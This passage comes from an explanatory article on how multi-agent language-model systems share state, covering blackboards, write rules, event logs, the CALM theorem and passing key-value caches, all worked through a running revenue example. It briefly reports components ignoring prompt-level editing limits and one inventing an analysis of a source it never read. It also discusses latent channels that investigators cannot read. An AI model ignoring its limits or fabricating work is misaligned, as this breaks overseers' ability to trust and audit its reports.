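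Yan proposes giving all the work to one continuous process that sees everything it has done so far. He cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which in June 2025 used helpers to answer questions but generally not to write code, and never worked in parallel with them. His argument thus supports letting all components read everything while restricting which ones can act, a position that Cognition revised in 2026. Yan also considered having components resolve conflicts by exchanging messages, but he judged that with 2025 models this would not be much more reliable than using a single instance.

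A shared store might prevent the mismatched styles while still letting the helpers work in parallel. The first helper could post "pixel art, 16 colors" before it started drawing, and the second could read this before choosing a style. This only works if helpers post their decisions early and keep checking the store for new ones.

### An accidental blackboard at Thoughtworks

Edwards-Alexander saw something like this at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. Ten engineers spent four days directing components to build a system that replans a simulated airline's flights, crews and passengers when something goes wrong. One repository held all the code and the plans in which the components recorded their progress. To find out early when pieces of code didn't work together, the engineers told the components to frequently save their changes to the repository and collect everyone else's. This also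 let the components see each other's plans.

One component was writing an evaluator, which checks whether a proposed recovery plan is valid, while another was writing the search for such plans. The search needed the evaluator, and both components' work plans noted where the two parts would have to connect. When one component marked a line of a work plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. After the first finished, the second found notes on how it had done the work. The engineers had not planned this coordination, but they began to use it. They told one component to watch the repository for a cost model that a colleague was having built, and to connect it when it arrived.

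Here, several components wrote to a common store, and Edwards-Alexander believes this helped them coordinate. He observed this without making a comparison, and he isn't convinced he could reliably reproduce it. He is also developing his own blackboard tool for programming projects. Still, the example shows a use for shared writing that Yan's argument leaves out. The plans mainly recorded who was doing what, which is useful only if it is up to date.

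### Lost updates and stale reads

Any store that several components can change at once is open to two well-known faults. One is the lost update, in which two writers start from the same version of an entry and the later one overwrites the other's change without detecting it. Suppose the searcher and the checker both open the same list of warnings about the firm's accounts, and each adds a warning and saves the whole list. Whichever saves last erases the other's addition.

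In a stale read, a component relies on a value that has since changed. The analyst might read $4.2 million and still be calculating when the checker corrects it to $2.4 million. Language models are vulnerable to stale reads because they work from a copy of the value in their context window. Correcting the store does not change that copy, so the analyst will still post 110%.

Hearsay-II's developers dealt with both faults when they designed it to run on several processors at once. *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving* (Fennell and Lesser, 1975) describes the main protections, which are locks and tags. A program that locks part of the blackboard has exclusive use of that part until it finishes, which prevents lost updates but makes other programs wait. A program that tags an entry lets others continue and receives a warning if one of them changes the entry. Before it writes anything that depends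 on the tagged entry, it locks the entries involved and checks for warnings. If the analyst had tagged the revenue figure, it would have received a warning and could have recalculated its result.

These protections slowed the system considerably. In Fennell and Lesser's simulations, coordinating parallel programs took about half of the running time. Four processors did the work of 3.8, but eight did the work of only 4.3, and sixteen did slightly less than eight did. When Fennell and Lesser removed the locks, supplied all the sound at once and provided more processors than the programs could use, the system did the work of 11.8 processors. Locks took little time to run but made programs wait the most, while tags took more time to run but caused less waiting.

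Designers of blackboards for language models mostly avoid the faults by restricting how agents write to them. In LbMAS, components take turns and post new messages instead of editing old ones, so two experts can't erase each other's work. In Salemi and colleagues' system, the helpers work in parallel, but each writes only its own reply. At Thoughtworks, a line marked as in progress served as an informal lock, though nothing enforced it.

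Stale reads are hard to prevent with frequent updates alone. At Thoughtworks, frequent updates overloaded the automated system that tests new code, so the engineers told the components to submit only larger, more coherent changes. The components then stopped getting regular updates on each other's progress. Edwards-Alexander concludes that coordination should have its own channel, separate from the code. That would reduce the load from frequent updates, but a component in the middle of a long step would still miss them unless the software interrupted it or made it check again before posting.

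### Crowded context

If every component reads everything, its context window fills with material it doesn't need, and accuracy tends to fall as the text grows. Salemi and colleagues tested an extreme case, a published method that puts all the available files into one model's prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method scored 7.7% and the blackboard scored 28.5%. The two systems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that access to information helps little if a model has to find it among hundreds of files.

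Supporters of sharing have proposed several remedies. Yan proposes using a separate model to compress the history of a long task into its main events and decisions. He warns that this is hard to get right, and Cognition trained a smaller model for it. Salemi and colleagues share only the requests, so that each helper's window contains its own files and the main component's window contains only the replies.

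Han and Zhang rely on the control unit to limit how many components read the blackboard in each round, and on the cleaner to shorten what those components read. To test the cleaner, Han and Zhang had it mark redundant messages instead of removing them. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.4% on general knowledge, from 54.0% to 53.5% on GPQA-Diamond and from 72.6% to 71.0% on MATH. They conclude that a blackboard needs this kind of management. However, the difference on GPQA-Diamond is one question. On MATH, changing only the maximum number of rounds moved the score between 71.6% and 74.8% without a steady trend, so the 1.6-point drop could easily be chance.

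### Inspecting a shared store afterwards

Some supporters argue that shared state also makes a system easier to audit. *Beyond Text-Passing* (2026), a workshop proposal, argues that passing text between components limits consistency, efficiency and auditability. It would replace the messages with a shared world model, causal graph and resource budget. The world model consists of typed entries and invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. People could use the causal graph, a form of derivation graph, to attribute a result to its causes.

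In the revenue example, one invariant might require the growth rate to match the two revenue figures. When the checker changed $4.2 million to $2.4 million, the stored rate of 110% would violate it, and the system could trigger a recalculation. The graph would show that the writer's sentence also needed revision. But no invariant of this kind would have caught the searcher's misreading, because 110% was consistent with the wrong figure.

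The proposal is a blueprint and reports no experiments. Its claim about auditing is plausible for the causal graph, but a developer could build the same graph over read-only artifacts. If components can overwrite entries, the graph must also store the overwritten values. A designer can easily leave these out. In the version of Hearsay-II that Fennell and Lesser describe, the blackboard held only current information, and old values survived only in local records for the programs that needed them.

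A cleaner that deletes messages makes this problem worse. Suppose the four components in the revenue example share a blackboard like the one in LbMAS. The searcher posts $4.2 million, and the analyst reads it and posts 110%. The critic objects to the revenue figure, and the searcher posts $2.4 million. The cleaner now finds two figures for the same year and removes the wrong one as useless. This helps the components, because none of them can use the wrong figure again. But the 110% is still there, and an investigator who reads the blackboard after the run will find no revenue figure that could have produced it. If the cleaner has also deleted the critic's objection, there may be no sign that the searcher made a mistake.

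The cleaner flags for removal any message that no longer helps answer the question, which usually includes refuted claims. But a refuted claim may be the most important entry for someone investigating a failure. In LbMAS, the cleaner must copy out each message it flags and explain why it is useless. If the software saves that output, an investigator can recover the message and the reason for its removal.

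A developer could also remove a message from the blackboard but keep it in an archive for people to read. The components' contexts would then be as short as after a deletion, so any gain in accuracy from cleaning should remain. Han and Zhang compared deletion only with marking, which left the redundant messages on the blackboard for every component to read.

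## The case for shared memory with rules on writing

An archive for removed messages would let components keep editing a blackboard while limiting what an edit can destroy. Supporters of rules on writing extend this idea, arguing that there are options between read-only artifacts and shared mutable memory. A system can let every component read a common store and still restrict who may change it, and how. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architecture, lists append-only access alongside read-only and read-write access.

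### Four rules applied to the revenue example

Under a single-writer rule, only one component may change a given piece of state, while others may read it or suggest changes. Suppose the searcher owns both revenue entries. When the checker finds the misreading, it can't overwrite $4.2 million, so it sends a correction to the searcher, which makes the change. This prevents lost updates, because no two components can change the same entry. But the change still erases the old value, the analyst may still be working from a stale copy, and the searcher might reject a valid correction.

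In an append-only log, components can add entries, but nobody can alter or remove them. The checker adds "$2.4 million" as a fifth entry, after the two revenue figures, the growth rate and the writer's sentence. The log still contains $4.2 million, and the order of the entries shows that the analyst did its calculation before the correction arrived. But a component that looks up this year's revenue now finds two figures.

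Supersession solves that problem by keeping the old entry but marking it as replaced by a newer one. The checker's entry identifies the $4.2 million entry as the one it replaces, so the software can give components only the new figure and show an investigator both. The store then holds the same five items as the read-only version of the example, plus a status for each. In the read-only version, a component that opens artifact 2 always gets $4.2 million, while a component that looks up this year's revenue in this store gets whichever figure is current. Supersession alone doesn't correct the 110% either.

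Developers can also limit which agents may read or write particular entries. They might let only the searcher and the checker write revenue figures, so that the writer can't change a number to suit its sentence. They might also hide the searcher's rough notes from the writer to keep its context short, but the writer would then miss anything important in them, such as the sale of a division.

### One writer with advisers

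Ten months after advising against multi-agent systems, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was running some that worked. In the arrangements he recommends, "writes stay single-threaded" and the other components contribute advice.

The simplest setup has one component that writes code and another that reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase). About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. These are the company's figures for its own product, and Yan does not report how many pull requests they cover or how many of the reported bugs were false alarms.

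According to Yan, the reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coder beforehand. It starts from the changed code and looks up anything else it needs, so hours of earlier work don't fill its context window. It can also question choices that the coder accepted from the user, such as an instruction to write something insecure. The coder then decides which of the reported bugs to fix, based on what it knows about what the user wants.

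Another of Cognition's advisers receives much more information. It is a stronger model that a smaller, cheaper one can consult at difficult points while writing code, and Yan recommends sending it a copy of the full context. This worked poorly when Cognition's own SWE-1.5 wrote the code, because it was bad at recognizing when to ask for help and what to ask. Yan reports real gains from pairing Claude and GPT models, but gives no figures.

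Neither adviser writes code, but one reads almost none of the coder's history and the other reads all of it. How much a component should read therefore seems to depend on its job, even when the rule on writing stays the same. Yan doesn't compare one writer with several under otherwise equal conditions, so his results are weak evidence for the single-writer rule. Cognition also runs a manager component that divides large projects among several helpers that write code, so in those projects the single-writer rule can apply only to each piece of the work.

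Even appending to a file may require a single writer. Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* describes Squad, a tool whose components keep their shared memory in text files in Git, which tracks every version of a project. Each component reads a common file of team decisions before it starts work. At first, components added their decisions directly to this file and corrupted it when several wrote at nearly the same time. Git did not always report a conflict, because each change looked valid on its own. Now each component writes its decision to a separate file in an inbox, and a process called the Scribe merges these into the common file.

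Squad's developers also moved some rules on writing from prompts into program code. A component can ignore an instruction not to edit a certain folder, but a program that checks each edit can block any that break the rule. The same program can stop a component from re-editing a file after a reviewer has rejected its work.

### Computing the current state from a log

Some systems treat an append-only log as their only authoritative record and calculate everything else from it, a technique called event sourcing. In the revenue example, ordinary code would read the five entries in order and produce a table of current values, including $2.4 million for this year's revenue. If somebody damaged the table, the code could rebuild it from the log.

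*ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) combines such a log with a single writer that is an ordinary program. The components can't write to the log or the project's files. They submit proposals in a fixed format, and the program checks each one against a schema and the permissions for that type of task. If the proposal passes, the program records it and changes the files. Nobody can reopen a completed task, so fixing a defect requires a new task.

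Dos Santos Filho tried this with four models working on a clinical dashboard, and the trial produced a log of 86 events over about 15 hours. At the time of the analysis, the models had completed 31 of the 50 tasks. The program had not rejected any proposals, so the trial doesn't show how well the program's checks catch bad ones.

*L3M* (2026) describes a similar writer called the sequencer. People, tools and models only send signals to its queue, and it alone adds to the log. It saves each record before starting the action the record authorizes, so after a crash it can determine from the log what remains to be done.

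The system in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) also stores every reply from a language model. When it replays a run, it uses these replies instead of calling the model again, so it reproduces the run exactly. Developers can also branch a run partway through. If they branch a 200-step run at step 150 to test a different setting, they pay for new model calls only from that step on.

Nakajima's demonstration investigates three companies and produces 671 events. Each claim, such as a 28% rise in one company's revenue, links to the source document, the component that wrote the claim and the request that component sent to the model. Nakajima does not claim that the design makes answers more accurate. In the revenue example, such links would have led an investigator to the searcher's misreading but would not have prevented it.

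### A memory service with versions and access limits

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested several of these rules on MemClaw, a live memory service. They built both the service and the software that tests it, so they have an interest in the results, though they report several unfavorable ones. They designed the service to prevent four kinds of failure:

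| Failure | How it could occur in the revenue example | Intended protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized leakage | The writer retrieves confidential notes meant only for the checker | Each entry has a scope that limits its readers |
| Stale propagation | The analyst keeps retrieving $4.2 million after the correction | New entries quickly become searchable, and old ones become inactive |
| Contradiction persistence | A search returns both revenue figures as current | The newer entry supersedes the older one |
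| Provenance collapse | Nobody can find out who wrote $4.2 million or where it came from | Each entry keeps its author, source and history |

When a component searches the store, the service first finds entries similar in meaning to the query. It then removes those the component is not allowed to read, resolves conflicts between versions and adds provenance before ranking the results.

In the provenance test, the test software wrote 50 chains of four entries, with each entry after the first linked to the one before it. The software then followed every chain back to the start and found the correct author at each step. Because the software supplied the links itself, the test shows only that the service preserves the links it receives. A component that runs on a language model might omit a source or name the wrong one.

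Supersession also worked, but only for entries that got into the store. The software submitted 200 pairs of contradictory statements. The service accepted both statements in 90 pairs, and it always marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. However, it rejected 206 of the 400 statements as duplicates. The service filters out duplicates before it checks for contradictions, and contradictory statements often have almost the same wording. "This year's revenue is $2.4 million" differs from the searcher's statement by two digits, so a filter like this could discard the correction and keep the error. Margalit and colleagues could not tell how many rejections happened for this reason and how many happened because their test sentences lacked variety.

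The service did not enforce all its limits on reading. A component with an entry's identifier could fetch the entry from another group without the necessary permission. The operators fixed this a day after the measurements, and 36 further attempts all failed. Searches also returned entries to components outside their scope in 72 of 164 cases, but in a separate test, none of 80 searches from outside a group found its entries.

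Margalit and colleagues report how reliably the service applies its rules. They did not compare it with another system or measure whether components did better work with the store.

### Deciding what a system should remember

Rules on writing can also govern the lessons a system carries from one task to the next. After the revenue report, the checker might propose a lasting rule that searchers must state whether a figure includes divisions the firm has sold. If accepted into the store, the rule would affect every later report. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that designers should decide explicitly who or what selects such memories.

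Cuadros and colleagues describe four ways to decide what enters shared memory. A system can keep everything that components write, keep only what passes automated tests, apply principles that people have written, or have a person approve each entry. The researchers don't rank these methods, but they consider tests suitable when the desired quality is measurable, and human approval more useful for qualities such as good judgment. Human approval is slower, though, and may introduce the reviewer's biases.

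In Cuadros and colleagues' design, only memory that all components share needs full approval. The archive, notes on current work, and each component's private memory have lighter rules. If an approved entry later proves wrong, a correction supersedes it. Cuadros and colleagues object to silently overwriting the entry because that removes the evidence that it failed.

Their own evidence comes from the records of one running system, whose shared memory held 12 events and eight principles. Before the system had approval rules, one memory file contained three false entries that remained until a later audit. After the rules were in place, the records show that a lesson became a shared principle with the operator's approval, and that a defective version of the system's register failed its review and a revised version passed. When a new component joined, it could read the shared memory while the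 notes on its own role stayed private.

Approval did not stop one component from later inventing an analysis of a source it had not read. The system recorded the failure, and the operator approved a new principle that components should abstain in such cases. Cuadros and colleagues present all of these records as illustrations and report no rates of false entries, so it is unclear whether approval made the memory more accurate.

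### The CALM theorem

Several of these rules make components wait for one another, which raises the question of when waiting is necessary. For ordinary programs, the CALM theorem gives an answer. The name stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, define a program P as monotonic if adding facts to its input never removes a conclusion. In symbols, for any two sets of facts S and T:

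If S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T).

According to the theorem, a program can run on several machines consistently and without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program runs consistently if it reaches the same result whatever order messages arrive in. Coordination is any communication beyond sharing the data itself, such as waiting for every other machine to confirm that it has nothing more to send.

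Listing the warnings in a firm's accounts is monotonic because the list only grows, even when several searchers post warnings in any order. The conclusion that the accounts contain no warnings is not monotonic, since one late warning would overturn it. A component can safely draw that conclusion only once it has confirmation that every searcher has finished.

A correction to the revenue figure also breaks the condition. Let S contain the original figures of $2.0 million and $4.2 million, and let T contain these and the checker's correction. If P calculates growth from the current figures, then P(S) = {110%} and P(T) = {20%}. The 110% is missing from P(T), so P is not monotonic. A writer that has received only S will report that revenue more than doubled, while one that has received T will report a 20% rise. The writer has to wait for the checker to finish, or its report will depend on when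 the correction arrives.

An append-only log removes only part of this problem. Adding an entry that supersedes an old value is monotonic, unlike overwriting the value, so every copy of the log can eventually contain the same entries without coordination. However, the answer to "what is this year's revenue?" can still change when a new entry supersedes an old one.

Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate this with Amazon's online shopping cart. The servers can record additions and deletions as two growing sets and will eventually agree on what is in the cart. But if a checkout request reaches a server before some of these changes, the server loses them. In a later design, the checkout request lists every change that came before it, and each server waits until it has processed them all. A revenue report could similarly list the checks it depends on, and the software could hold the report back until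 the log contains their results.

### How far the theorem applies to language models

*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) applies the theorem to work that several components share. The task remains monotonic if the checker only adds a page reference to a correct figure, but it requires coordination if the checker replaces the figure.

Ju illustrated this with ten business tasks and three language models. In one version, an orchestrating component planned the work, passed on intermediate results and reconciled conflicts. In the other, each component received only its own part of the task, and a program joined the outputs. Without coordination, no model produced a valid result on any of the four tasks that involved dividing a limited resource, such as a budget. On four tasks with independent parts, 90% to 100% of the uncoordinated results were valid. Coordination repaired most of the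 failures but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens.

These failures don't show which writing rule a system needs. The uncoordinated components couldn't read one another's requests, so they had no way to stay within a joint budget. Read access alone might have prevented some of the failures. The classification also depends on how developers divide the work. When Ju reclassified ten tasks under other reasonable assumptions, three changed between monotonic and non-monotonic.

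Ju assumes that the same input always produces the same result, which is not true of language models. Adding text to a model's context can also change its conclusion, even if the new text doesn't contradict anything. A component may therefore withdraw a conclusion even though the log it reads has only grown, and two components that read the same entries in a different order may disagree.

The theorem still applies to the log and to ordinary monotonic code that processes it. Recording a model's conclusion as a statement about what happened also helps, because "The analyst calculated 110% from entries 1 and 2" remains true after the correction, even though the growth rate is wrong. Developers can therefore ensure that all copies of the history eventually match, but they can't assume that components will produce the same conclusions from it. Hellerstein and Alvaro leave open whether a broader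 version of the theorem could cover programs whose results are only statistically equivalent.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) uses the theorem to interpret an experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, in which components planned trips and recorded what they learned in a shared, append-only notebook. With the notebook and an orchestrator, 25% of the plans passed, compared with 7.5% for a single component. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed no locks because components never edited earlier entries. This explains why they could add to it safely, but not why the plans improved. The plans might have improved because components read one another's findings, which an editable notebook would also have allowed.

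### What the rules cost

Most rules on writing add a delay between finding something and sharing it. In the writing mode that Margalit and colleagues tested, a new entry was searchable as soon as its write finished, which took a median of 1.8 seconds. When many writes arrived together, the slowest 1% took over 19 seconds. Dos Santos Filho estimates that checking proposals adds less than a second per event, and that the required format adds 200 to 500 tokens to each model call.

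A single writer can also become a bottleneck, because every change has to pass through it. If the writer is a language model, the proposals it receives may fill its context window. If a person approves entries, they will usually be slower than a program. Cuadros and colleagues leave open how to divide the work among several people who may disagree.

Developers have some choice about where components wait. According to *Complete CALM* (2026), earlier results on the theorem show that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere, but not where to put it. Hellerstein and Alvaro recommend keeping coordination away from steps that users are waiting for. In the revenue example, the writer could draft its report while the checker works, and only publication would have to wait.

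Keeping old versions takes storage, although a log of short text entries can be small. The 86 events in dos Santos Filho's trial took up about 15 kilobytes. A log that includes every model reply will be larger. Markers for deleted entries also accumulate, and before the machines can discard them, they must agree on which ones to remove.

Limited space in the context window is often a more serious problem. Squad's developers sort memories by whether components always load them, load them when needed or leave them in an archive. In one benchmark, this reduced the text a component loaded from 3,540 to 1,601 bytes, and the component could still retrieve everything tested. Microsoft warns that summarizing the memories is riskier because a summary may omit the reason for a decision.

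Designers also have to define which version is current. In computer hardware, a memory consistency model specifies when one processor's writes become visible to the others, and in what order. Yu and colleagues observe that nobody has formally defined an equivalent for systems of language model components. Such systems also need a way to reconcile conflicting entries when a component reads them, including any whose meanings conflict.

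The SIGARCH post suggests comparing timestamps, ranking sources, seeking consensus or asking a person when the stakes are high. Timestamps are easy to compare, but if the searcher repeated its misreading after the checker's correction, $4.2 million would become current again. Ranking the checker above the searcher would prevent this, provided the checker is right. Some apparent conflicts don't need resolving. If the firm sold a division, revenue figures with and without it can both be correct, and marking either as superseded could hide the one the analyst needs.

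## The case for passing internal model state instead of text

The designs described so far have different rules on writing, but they all share information as text. Supporters of another design want components to pass on the numbers a model computes while it reads, instead of text.

Supporters argue that writing loses information. Suppose the searcher's model rates $4.2 million and $2.4 million as almost equally likely readings of the accounts. Its internal state may reflect that uncertainty, but its message contains only one figure. *Beyond tokens* lists uncertainty, alternatives and relevant detail among the things a text message may omit. Supporters also argue that writing wastes time, because the sender produces its message one token at a time and the receiver then has to process all of it again.

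### The key-value cache

The main methods pass on the sender's key-value cache. A language model runs each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a key and a value for the token, both lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the model computes another list, the query, and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the result. Keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a cache instead of computing them again.

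A second copy of the same model can use this cache directly. The software puts the sender's keys and values in front of the receiver's own in every layer, and the receiver continues as if it had processed the sender's text itself. *Agent Primitives* (2026) also renumbers the token positions so that the two caches form one continuous sequence. A different model would compute different keys and values from the same text, so it generally needs a translated cache.

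### LatentMAS: one model, several copies

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of one model. In its sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn.

The planner first reads the question and its instructions. A model normally turns the output of its last layer into a token and takes that token as its next input. The planner instead multiplies the output by a fixed matrix, which makes it resemble a normal input, and feeds the result back in. It repeats this for up to 80 steps. The software then places the planner's whole cache, which covers what it read and these steps, in front of the critic's. The critic and the refiner work the same way, and only the solver writes text. The method needs no training.

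Zou and colleagues also estimate how much more information a step could carry than a token. They assume that each output combines *d* independent features, and that each feature is positive, negative or absent. One output then has 3^d possible values, and a sequence of *m* steps has 3^(dm). A text of *n* tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, has V^n possible values. It can represent every possible sequence of steps only if

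V^n ≥ 3^(dm), which means n ≥ dm × log 3 / log V.

For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, each step of internal state can carry at most as much information as about 236 tokens of text. This limit doesn't show that the model puts that much useful information into a step.

The researchers tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions. The table shows accuracy and running time on five of them with Qwen3-8B.

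| Test | One instance | Four components using text | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.1%, 449 s | 92.3%, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 543 s |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91.0%, 266 s | 94.6%, 2,059 s | 94.4%, 703 s |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0%, 476 s | 75.0%, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 928 s |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 64.8%, 1,064 s | 69.5%, 3,628 s | 74.6%, 1,275 s |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0%, 421 s | 53.3%, 2,808 s | 56.7%, 688 s |

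On average, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate than the text version in this arrangement and 4.6% more accurate in one where several specialists report to a summarizer. It generated 71% fewer tokens in the first and 84% fewer in the second, and ran about four times as fast in both. The paper's headline gain of 14.6% is relative to a single instance, and the text version achieves most of that gain too. The accuracy advantage over text is small and uneven (on AIME 2024 it is one question out of 30), but the savings in time and tokens are large.

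Unlike components in the text version, LatentMAS components exchange messages that a person can't read, reason without text, and receive everything the sender read as well as its conclusions. Zou and colleagues tried to separate these factors by letting components reason without text but communicate in text. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. However, each message contained only the last 128 tokens of the sender's text, which may explain the drop.

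### Cache-to-Cache: translating between models

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected models of different kinds in *Cache-to-Cache*. One model, the sharer, supplies its cache to another, the receiver, which produces the answer. Both models first process the same question. The software matches up their tokens and pairs their layers, starting from the last. For each pair of layers, a small network called a fuser combines the two caches into an adjustment and adds it to the receiver's cache. A gate in each layer switches the adjustment on or off. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples and left both models unchanged.

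The Cache-to-Cache experiments used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, with three different sharers, on four multiple-choice tests. Depending on the sharer, Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's average accuracy by 9.6 to 11.9 percentage points and beat exchanging text by 3.1 to 5.4 points. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer, writing a message took 1.3 seconds on one of the tests, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. Overall, Cache-to-Cache was between 1.5 and 14 times as fast as text. The largest speedup came with a sharer that often ignored instructions and was slow to write its messages.

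Part of the gain in accuracy comes from training. Averaged over the four tests, the receiver scored 37.0% alone and 42.6% with text from Qwen2.5-0.5B. When Fu and colleagues trained the receiver on the same data without a sharer, it scored 41.5%. It scored 46.4% with a second copy of itself as the sharer and 48.0% with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer. Using a different model as the sharer therefore added only about 1.6 points.

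### A receiver that hasn't seen the question

In Cache-to-Cache, the receiver can already read the question. The analyst in the revenue example has a harder task because it has never seen the accounts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest results for this case in *See What I See, Know What I Think*. They trained an adapter to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have computed from the same text, then trained it further to help the receiver produce good answers.

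The tests covered six pairings of Qwen3 models in which only the sender saw the question. Receivers answered 82% to 91% of GSM8K questions correctly with the translated cache, compared with 19% to 57% with only a text message. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B solved 81.6% using a cache from Qwen3-8B, without being shown the problems. It solved 63.2% when it received text instead, even though it could also read the problems. Across the three main tests, the text version needed about five times as much computation.

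The adapter performed worse outside the tests it was trained for. When both models were given the question, passing text worked better than the adapter on a test of general knowledge and in five of six comparisons on medical questions. Each new pair of models also needs its own adapter, and a cache uses more memory than text. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids this training by blending two models' caches directly, but the caches must have the same dimensions.

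In another experiment, two components each read a document before anyone had asked a question, and a third then answered using both. With Qwen3-8B as the senders and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, the receiver gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time from caches and 23.8% of the time from text. The text version forwarded the complete documents, so the gap can't be due to information lost in writing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the form of the evidence matters. But they had also trained the adapter for this task, which could explain much of the difference.

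### Whether the receiver uses the content

A better score doesn't prove that the receiver used the information in a cache. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver in LatentMAS a cache from the wrong question. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was 93.7% with either the right cache or the wrong one. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from another question lowered it by only 0.4, so most of the benefit didn't depend on which question the cache came from.

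The result was very different when only the sender had the facts. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four invented names with matching code words, then asked the receiver which name went with a given word. The receiver answered all 1,500 questions correctly with a cache of those pairs, and 23% to 25% with a cache of irrelevant pairs. In the same test, they detected no transfer of such facts through Cache-to-Cache, but Fu and colleagues had trained its fuser on cases where both models read the same input.

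Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a more mixed pattern in LatentMAS. On mathematics problems, messages raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points, but messages from the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3. LatentMAS can therefore pass on facts, but its scores on standard tests are weak evidence that it did so on those tests. It is probably most useful in systems like the one in the revenue example, where the sender has read something the receiver hasn't.

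### Unchangeable but unreadable

Suppose the revenue system uses LatentMAS, and the software saves every cache as a read-only file with its author, step and inputs. The searcher misreads the accounts and passes its cache to the analyst, which passes a longer one to the writer. The writer then reports that revenue "more than doubled".

Nobody can alter the searcher's cache, and an investigator knows which component produced it and which later caches build on it. But the cache contains only numbers, so the investigator can't find $4.2 million or 110% by reading it. In Qwen3-4B, there are 288 keys and 288 values for every token, going by the cache structure that Chen and colleagues describe. With text artifacts, the investigator could compare the searcher's figure with the accounts and see the mistake. Making the caches unchangeable therefore isn't enough to make a conclusion traceable, because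 they show the route the information took but not where it became wrong.

Integrity checks on a cache have the same limit. *KVMARK* (2026) watermarks a cache to reveal changes made in transit. The watermark could help show that the analyst received exactly what the searcher sent, but not that the content was correct.

Even when a cache is labeled, it can be unclear which component contributed what. LatentMAS joins caches end to end, so the software can record where each component's contribution begins. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this kind of cache as a growing memory of what a component inherited and what it added. In Cache-to-Cache, however, the fuser adds its adjustment to the receiver's own numbers, so the sharer's contribution isn't stored separately. An investigator would need copies of both original caches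 to trace it.

If the caches were saved, an investigator could still replace the searcher's cache with one based on the correct figure and rerun the later steps. If the growth rate changed from 110% to 20%, the error probably came from the searcher. But the investigator would first need to suspect the revenue figure, which is easier when they can read it.

### Turning the state back into words

Supporters can reply that software could translate the state into text when people need it. One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, the numbers inside another model's layers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles give vague answers and invent things. An oracle may also recover the text a model read and base its answer on that text. In the revenue example, it might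 recover the accounts and report $2.4 million, although the searcher had used $4.2 million.

An investigator can't rely on the oracle's stated confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models trained on a secret word that never appeared in their output. The oracles' numerical statements of confidence gave no useful signal. Having an oracle score a list of possible answers worked best. An investigator who already suspected a transposed figure could have the oracle score $4.2 million against $2.4 million. Without such a list, the best guide was how often an oracle gave the same answer in 20 attempts.

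Other researchers are trying to make these readings easier to check. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text, so a person can inspect the reconstruction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) checks individual claims in an explanation against the text the model had read. None of these four studies tests a cache that one component passed to another, so their results may not apply to such caches.

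Fu and colleagues say that sending no explicit text may improve privacy, but a tool that lets an investigator read a cache would also let anyone else who obtained the cache read it.

A narrower method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts one fact from the internal state. Zhang and Emu, for example, probe messages for whether the sender's answer was correct. They point out that the receiver may not use information that a probe can find. An investigator would therefore also need to change the message and see whether the receiver's output changes.

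LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each component writes a text response from the same context while still passing on its cache. Zou and colleagues checked 100 of these texts by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong.

This shows that the text and the answer tend to be right or wrong together, but not that the text describes what was in the cache. The same model produces both from the same question, so a confusing question could cause errors in both. In one of the paper's examples, a doll "costs as much as 3 action figures and one red car costs 4 dollars". The refiner's text adds the car's price to the doll's, and the solver then gives a total of $54 instead of $50. Zou and colleagues attribute the error to the refiner. But the critic's text had already made the doll's price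 depend on the car, and the solver, which also reads the question, could have misread it on its own.

Writing text at every step also loses much of the time saved by passing caches. Developers could require only a short summary with the important figures, but the receiver would still have two sources, the summary and the cache. If the summary gave revenue as $2.4 million while the cache carried $4.2 million, the investigator would have a readable record of a figure the analyst might never have used.

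## Can a wrong conclusion be traced to the step that caused it?

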